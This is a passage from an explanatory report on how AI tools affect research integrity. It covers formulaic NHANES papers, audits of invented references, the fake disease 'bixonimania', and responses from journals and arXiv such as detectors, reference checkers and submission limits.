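The reply is probably right about most papers, but word counts can't prove it. They can't be used to tell whether a model wrote a paragraph or only polished it, or whether a model chose the analysis. Polishing can also make claims sound firmer, as with the student essay that lost its "perhaps". Gartenberg and colleagues found less hedging in AI-heavy abstracts. Someone who reads only the abstract could be too confident in a result even when the tables are correct.

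### Formulaic papers from real data

The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines roughly 10,000 people in each two-year round. Anyone can download the data, and free software loads it directly into a statistics program. The latest round has more than 700 variables.

*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that each linked one predictor in NHANES to one health condition. Researchers published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to October 9.

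AI's role in the increase is less certain than the increase itself. Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, are using AI to produce such papers, but they didn't test the papers for AI text. The number of papers also jumped from four to 33 in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year. Ready-made code and pressure to publish may have started the boom, and language models may then have made it easier to continue.

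The papers have a statistical problem whether a person or an AI wrote them. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If a researcher tested 700 variables unrelated to depression for a link to it, about 35 would look significant. A team that ran all 700 tests would know to correct for this, but nobody does when each test becomes a separate paper.

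Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers, and none of them corrected for multiple tests. Suchak and colleagues did so afterwards, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli method. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

corrected p = p × (28 / rank) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28)

The sum in the last bracket is about 3.93. The link between depression and muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008 and ranked 15th, so its corrected p-value is 0.008 × 28/15 × 3.93, or 0.059, which is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 findings remained significant after the correction.

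That number depends on the method. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction omits the last bracket, and all 28 findings would have survived it. But those 28 are only the published results, and researchers probably ran more tests. If they ran 100, even the milder method would leave 13. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that the right number of tests is hard to determine. Surviving the correction also doesn't make a finding useful. One surviving finding links depression to an overactive bladder, but people were surveyed only once, so the data can't show which came first or whether something else caused both.

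Researchers can also look for significance by choosing which years to analyse. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the available data. Two of these linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. The papers generally don't explain such choices, though there may be good reasons for them.

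*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES papers that covered the same predictor and condition as at least one other paper. Their number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. Three pairings of predictor and condition had six papers each. Repeating an analysis can be a useful check, but the six papers are not independent findings because they use the same survey.

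### Invented references

A chatbot asked for sources can invent a paper with a plausible title, the names of real researchers and a suitable journal. Authors who don't look the reference up may publish it. Several teams have counted how often this happens.

The best-known audit, *Fabricated citations* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), covered biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts. It reported that the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined a sample from the same archive and three collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses a count by the detection company GPTZero of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.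 *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) covers survey articles about language models.

| Audit | What it checked | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046, in 2,810 papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints, from 2020 on | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 |
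| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | 100, in 53 papers |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* | 50 survey articles | About 0.14% of references |

The two large audits are similar in size, but their rates of invented references differ about 27-fold. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central in August 2025 were invented, or nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. Topaz and colleagues found 51 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

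The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper would not normally have. They found that 91% of the references they flagged were invented, but didn't measure how many invented ones they missed, so their count is likely to be much too low. Zhao and colleagues counted titles they couldn't find anywhere and subtracted the rate from before ChatGPT. Their estimate could be too high if real titles have become harder to match for some other reason, and their annual total assumes that the trend up to August continued. The exact number remains uncertain, but both audits show a steep rise from mid-2024.

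Smaller audits also show increases. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 17 invented references at a computing education conference in 2026, up from three the year before.

Rare errors are difficult to count, though. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* put the rate of invented references at 17%, but nearly all of that came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references. If the true rate is 0.14%, a tool that wrongly flags 1% of genuine references as invented will flag about seven genuine references for every invented one.

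AI probably caused most of the increase in invented references. Zhao and colleagues found more of them in papers with more AI-style writing, and in fields where such writing was more common. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit by Topaz and colleagues could not determine what caused the cases it found, and that the causes might include paper mills and deliberate misconduct.

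An invented reference by itself is fairly weak evidence against a paper's results. Of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified, 91% had only one or two invented references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many were probably honest mistakes (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). In the same article, Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that the audit didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. The psychologist's result would stand if she had cited a nonexistent paper on the history of flood relief, but it would be in doubt if she had taken her estimate of normal donations from such a paper. At the extreme, Topaz and colleagues found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were invented, and there is little reason to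 trust anything in it.

Hosseini thinks real references that don't support the claim are a bigger problem than invented ones. Zhao and colleagues agree that these are more common and harder to detect. Their audit looked only for titles that don't exist, so it would miss an error like one in *Testing Our Foundations*, where the title and conference were real but every listed author was wrong.

### Invented studies and an invented disease

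In 2024, Haider and colleagues published *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, an early attempt to find fabricated papers. They searched for phrases that ChatGPT used about its limits, such as "as of my last knowledge update", and identified 139 papers with undisclosed ChatGPT text. Most were outside the main indexed journals, and more than half dealt with health, the environment or computing.

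Such a phrase proves that somebody pasted in text without reading it, but the study may still have taken place. The search would also miss anyone who deleted the phrase. The word "fabricated" in the title therefore covers both AI-written prose and possibly invented research, and the 139 papers don't show how common either is.

In a later case, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, supposedly a discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. They posted two blog articles and two preprints about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name meant "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked a colleague on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper included the sentence "This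 entire paper is made up."

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was explaining its cause. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to questions that mentioned eyelid discolouration but not the disease. Copilot and Gemini can search the web, so they may have found the posts through a search rather than in their training data.

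In November 2024, the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence in the Discussion described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited a source for it. *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors had lost confidence in the work because three references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision.

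This is good evidence that chatbots and researchers repeat a false study without reading it. It doesn't show that AI wrote the retracted paper, because the authors could have found the preprint through an ordinary search. The notice also includes no claim that the 250 patients were invented. Nothing the study measured depended on bixonimania, so the retracted paper's data may be good, even though the editors no longer trusted its authors to be careful.

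### How false items reach reviews and AI search tools

A systematic review tries to find all the studies on a question, often to pool their results in a meta-analysis. An invented reference shouldn't affect the pooled estimate, because it has no results and a reviewer who looks for the full text won't find it. It can still end up in the text of a review if someone copies it from another paper's reference list.

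Topaz said that some of the invented references his team found already "appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care", according to Columbia Nursing. He didn't name a review whose conclusion had changed or a patient who had received the wrong treatment as a result, so harm to patients is a reasonable fear but hasn't been demonstrated. Review articles seem to have more invented references than other papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives their rate as 16.7 per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. Review articles can include informal overviews as well as systematic reviews.

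Later checks don't remove most invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints that had untraceable references, and found that 85.3% of the references they judged to be invented were still there. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the audit by Topaz and colleagues, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works.

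Formulaic papers are more likely to affect a meta-analysis because they contain real numbers from a respected survey. If researchers publish only the years and predictors that gave significant results, the pooled effect will be too large, even though every number is correct. A careful reviewer would notice that six papers used the same survey and include only one, but would have to decide which. The most striking result may come from the least defensible choice of years. The GRADE Working Group's warning about a noisier environment is mainly about papers like these. Suchak and colleagues showed that there are many of them, but did not check whether they had changed the conclusions of any meta-analyses.

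A wholly invented experiment could do the most damage, since a meta-analysis gives more weight to larger studies and a fabricator can claim any number of participants. Suppose nine genuine studies of equal size each find an effect of 0.20, and an invented one reports 0.80 with four times as many participants as each of them. The pooled effect is then (9 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.80) / 13, or 0.38, nearly double the true figure. None of the audits above looked for invented experiments, so there is no estimate of how common they are. The closest documented case is a pair of untraceable patient datasets whose use in review articles Gibson and colleagues tracked, and nobody has shown that AI produced them.

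AI search tools have no step equivalent to a reviewer asking for the full text. The bixonimania experiment showed that these tools would pass on a false study to people asking about real symptoms, but it did not show that anyone was harmed. Researchers also fear that new models will learn invented references from published papers, but so far this is a prediction.

Invented references are already getting into the databases that people use to check them. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries matched no real publication. Both large audits used Google Scholar as their last check. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so an invented reference would pass if enough authors copied it.

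## What journals and preprint servers have tried

Journals, conferences and preprint servers have responded to AI-written papers with disclosure rules, text detectors, reference checks and limits on submissions. These measures mostly deal with the paper, not the data. Suppose the psychologist submits her flood paper without knowing that a chatbot wrote 80 of her 800 explanations. The table shows what an editor could learn from each measure.

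| Measure | What it can establish | Would it reveal the 80 answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | What authors admit to using | No, because she doesn't know about them |
| Text detector run on the paper | Whether the prose resembles AI text | No |
| Reference check | Whether the cited works exist | No |
| Submission limit | Nothing about any one paper | No |
| Author identity check | Who submitted the paper | No |
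| Deposited data and code | Whether others can repeat the analysis | Only if the file includes something like typing records |
| Preregistration | Which analysis she planned | Only if the plan includes checks for AI |
| Checklist for online samples | How she recruited and screened people | No, but it would show whether she had looked |

### Disclosure

Since April 2024, BMJ Group, a publisher of medical journals, has required authors to disclose and describe any use of AI. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found that only 5.7% of 25,114 papers submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals by November 2024 disclosed any. The JAMA Network, another medical publisher, began asking authors about AI in 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found that 2.7%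 of 82,829 manuscripts declared it. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

Actual use was almost certainly higher. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50–76% of researchers said they used AI, but those researchers may not have used it on every manuscript. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated from word frequencies that AI helped with 31% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, which is a closer comparison, though it covers different journals.

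The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) compared detected and disclosed AI use in submissions to its journals. The detector Pangram flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts from the first half of 2025, but only 9% of all submissions included a disclosure of AI use. Even if every disclosure accompanied a flagged abstract, about three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts had none. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that the publisher requires disclosure.

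Some of those authors may have misunderstood what they had to disclose. According to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, the AACR let authors use AI to revise or translate their own text in abstracts for its 2026 annual meeting, and required disclosure only if AI produced something new. A researcher could easily assume the journals had the same rule. The gap between detected and declared use is therefore good evidence that disclosure is incomplete, but not that three-quarters of these authors were dishonest.

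Authors mostly disclose harmless uses. In the BMJ Group study, 87% of those who disclosed AI use said it had improved their writing, and only 87 submissions reported using it to generate data or other output. Editors would most want to know about generative use, but authors who invent data have little reason to disclose it.

The study reports that disclosure was highest in Europe, at 31.0%, but that figure is probably Europe's share of all disclosures, which would make its disclosure rate about 6.8%. A 31% disclosure rate would mean about 2,022 disclosures from Europe's 6,523 submissions, more than the 1,431 from the whole world.

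ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if their authors used AI extensively and didn't disclose it. For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS requires authors to write the text substantially themselves, use AI only for minor edits and state how they used it. To enforce such rules, organisers need a way to detect undeclared AI text.

### Detectors applied to papers

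Detector scores are hard to interpret when a person and a model both worked on a paper. Suppose a detector scores each of ten paragraphs from 0 to 1 and averages the results. A paper could score 0.5 because AI wrote five of the paragraphs, or because the author wrote all ten and had a chatbot edit them. The average doesn't show what the AI did, and it is not the probability that AI wrote the paper. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale used average scores for the AACR's analysis and could not distinguish generated text from edited or translated text.

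The detector rarely flagged text that people had written. It flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release (0.22%). In 2024, it flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts (23%). If its false-positive rate hadn't changed, at most about 26 of the 2024 flags would have been mistakes.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, also found no false positives when they ran Pangram on computer science papers from 2020–2022. A second method, which uses adjectives to estimate how much of a collection is AI-generated, wrongly put the AI share at 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers from those years, so they had to correct its later estimates.

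Testing a detector on papers from before chatbots were widely used can't show how much AI text it misses. It may also underestimate how often the detector wrongly flags human writing today, because some people have since picked up words that chatbots overuse.

Neither study gives a separate false-positive rate for people writing in a second language, but the AACR's figures limit how large it could be. Suppose half of the older manuscripts came from countries where English isn't the main language, and all 40 false positives were among them. The rate for those authors would still be about 0.43%. In the full data, the detector flagged authors at institutions in English-speaking countries less than half as often as other authors. Most of that difference must come from real use of AI, probably often for translation or editing. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would therefore reject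 second-language writers more often than others, even if its detector made no mistakes.

Evanko and Di Natale found that editors rejected papers with AI text more often before peer review, wherever the authors worked. People who rely heavily on AI may submit weaker papers anyway, as the submissions to *Organization Science* suggested. A positive score for AI text still isn't evidence that a finding is false, because a chatbot may have translated an accurate report of a sound trial. A person can also write up invented data without AI.

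The AACR also banned AI from peer review in late 2023. The number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year and then started rising again. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than half, but by their counts it was 26%. With numbers this small, the drop could easily be due to chance.

### Checking references

Software that checks references finds the reference list in a paper, separates each entry into parts such as the title and authors, and looks for a matching record. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) calls these steps extraction, recognition and matching. The tool described in *CheckIfExist* (2026) searches Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for publications, and two large research indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.

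A reference may have no match because it was invented, because the software misread the file, or because the databases don't include the book or report. A match shows that the work exists, but not that it supports the claim it is cited for.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references had problems, including wrong authors and identifiers, and works that could not be traced.

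| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even HalluCiteChecker, which raised the fewest false alarms, flagged 28% of the sound references. At that rate, an editor handling a paper with 50 sound references would have to check 14 of them by hand. The references came from only three documents, so the rates could be quite different in others. Still, none of these tools is accurate enough to be the only basis for rejecting a paper.

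Sakai and colleagues found that simple title matching worked well for detecting invented references in papers with many unmatched references. When only a few were unmatched, the cause was often an error in reading the file. Most papers with invented references have only a few, so the method is less reliable for them.

Penalties have become much harsher. In May 2026, arXiv, the largest preprint server, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI output. 404 Media lists invented references and leftover chatbot remarks as examples. In one such remark, the chatbot tells the author to replace illustrative data in a table with real numbers from the experiment. Such a remark is much stronger evidence against a result than an invented reference, because the numbers in the table may be made up.

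Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year ends. Some must then submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction. Co-authors usually share responsibility if they agreed to be on the paper. When a member of a collaboration of thousands breaks the rule, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration.

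Language-technology conferences have also become strict about citations. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers. ACL rejected papers for this and told their authors to resubmit through the normal process. EMNLP, another conference in the field, arranged for GPTZero's software to check every reference and for senior committee members to verify the ones it flagged. According to GPTZero, a single unverifiable reference can lead to rejection and make all the paper's authors ineligible for the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

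The NeurIPS board seemed unsure what to do about the 53 accepted papers with invented references, according to the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). The post raises the question of whether such papers should be retracted or corrected. Correcting a paper makes sense when its results don't depend on the invented reference. A harsh penalty is easier to defend for future papers, because authors would know the rule in advance and can look up their own references.

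Research-integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted it could be enforced at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson says detection tools soon become less useful because AI changes and users adapt. The audit by Topaz and colleagues ended in February 2026, before the ban, so it can't show whether the threat of a ban has made invented references less common.

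### Limits on submissions

On October 31, 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). According to 404 Media, arXiv argued that AI had made papers without new results quick and easy to write.

Elazar and Antoniak tested whether the rule targeted the right papers. In 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of computer science reviews and position papers as AI-generated, compared with 23.3% of other papers. But there are far more of the other papers, so about six in seven AI-generated papers would have remained even if the rule had kept out every AI-generated review and position paper. The rule also affects fields very unevenly, because reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of papers in the Computers and Society category, which includes research on people,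 but only 2.4% in Computer Vision.

The restriction did not stop the growth in submissions. arXiv received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, 2026, it limited each author to two new submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) reports that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time.

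In October, the first month under the limit, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The daily rate was only about 1% higher than in September, which has one fewer day. Submissions had been growing quickly, from about 30,000 a month between March and July, so the limit may have slowed that growth. One month isn't enough to tell, especially since submissions may vary with the academic year.

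澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet summarising a *Nature* report, quotes Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University, who thinks the limit won't hold back research, since two preprints a month is already a lot of work. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland points out that co-authors can take turns submitting, so a team of four could still post eight papers a month. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, says rejected papers will go to other sites, and wants servers to check code and references instead. Sigurðsson admits that the limit also delays good papers.

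SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, allows one paper per author per week. Its director, Philip Cohen, says that people sometimes have a good reason to post three at once, but that a rapid series of papers is more often a sign of AI-generated work.

In 2025, publishers including PLOS and Frontiers also tightened their screening of papers based on open health datasets such as NHANES. Screening can target the weakness of these papers better than a monthly limit can, because an editor can search for earlier papers on the same predictor and condition, or ask why the author used only some of the available years.

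### Identity, data and research plans

Checking who the authors are can expose some fabricated papers. Sigurðsson says people have listed entire collaborations as authors without telling them. A confirmation email to each listed author could catch this. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, even if they have an academic email address. Neither step would help with the flood study, because the psychologist is a real researcher with a real university address.

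Depositing raw data and code lets others repeat a researcher's calculations and look for duplicated rows or impossible values, which makes an invented experiment riskier to publish. But if her file contains 80 explanations written by AI rather than by participants, anyone who runs her code will get the same wrong result.

Preregistration would hold the psychologist to her hypothesis and exclusion rules, but it is less useful for public datasets, because someone can search NHANES for a significant result first and register the plan afterwards. It also doesn't improve the answers. She could follow a plan to recruit 800 adults and compare their donations just as easily if some of the answers came from AI agents.

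Lin proposes a minimum reporting checklist for vulnerable online studies in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. For the flood study, a useful checklist would cover which platform supplied the participants and when, what the researcher told them about AI, which checks she used, how many people failed each one, and whether the result changed without them. A reviewer would notice if she hadn't checked, though her answers wouldn't prove that people wrote the explanations. Lin also wants transparency rules that don't make the checks easy to defeat.

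Lin also recommends analysing how sensitive a result is to contamination. This could be more useful to a reviewer than a list of checks, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the AI answers. Suppose the psychologist finds that the family's story raises donations by 60 cents, and assumes that AI answers average $3 more than human ones. AI use alone could produce that difference only if it were 20 percentage points more common among people who read the family's story than among those who read the district figures. A reviewer could reasonably dismiss that explanation for a sample from a well-run direct panel, but not for one collected on MTurk in its last months.
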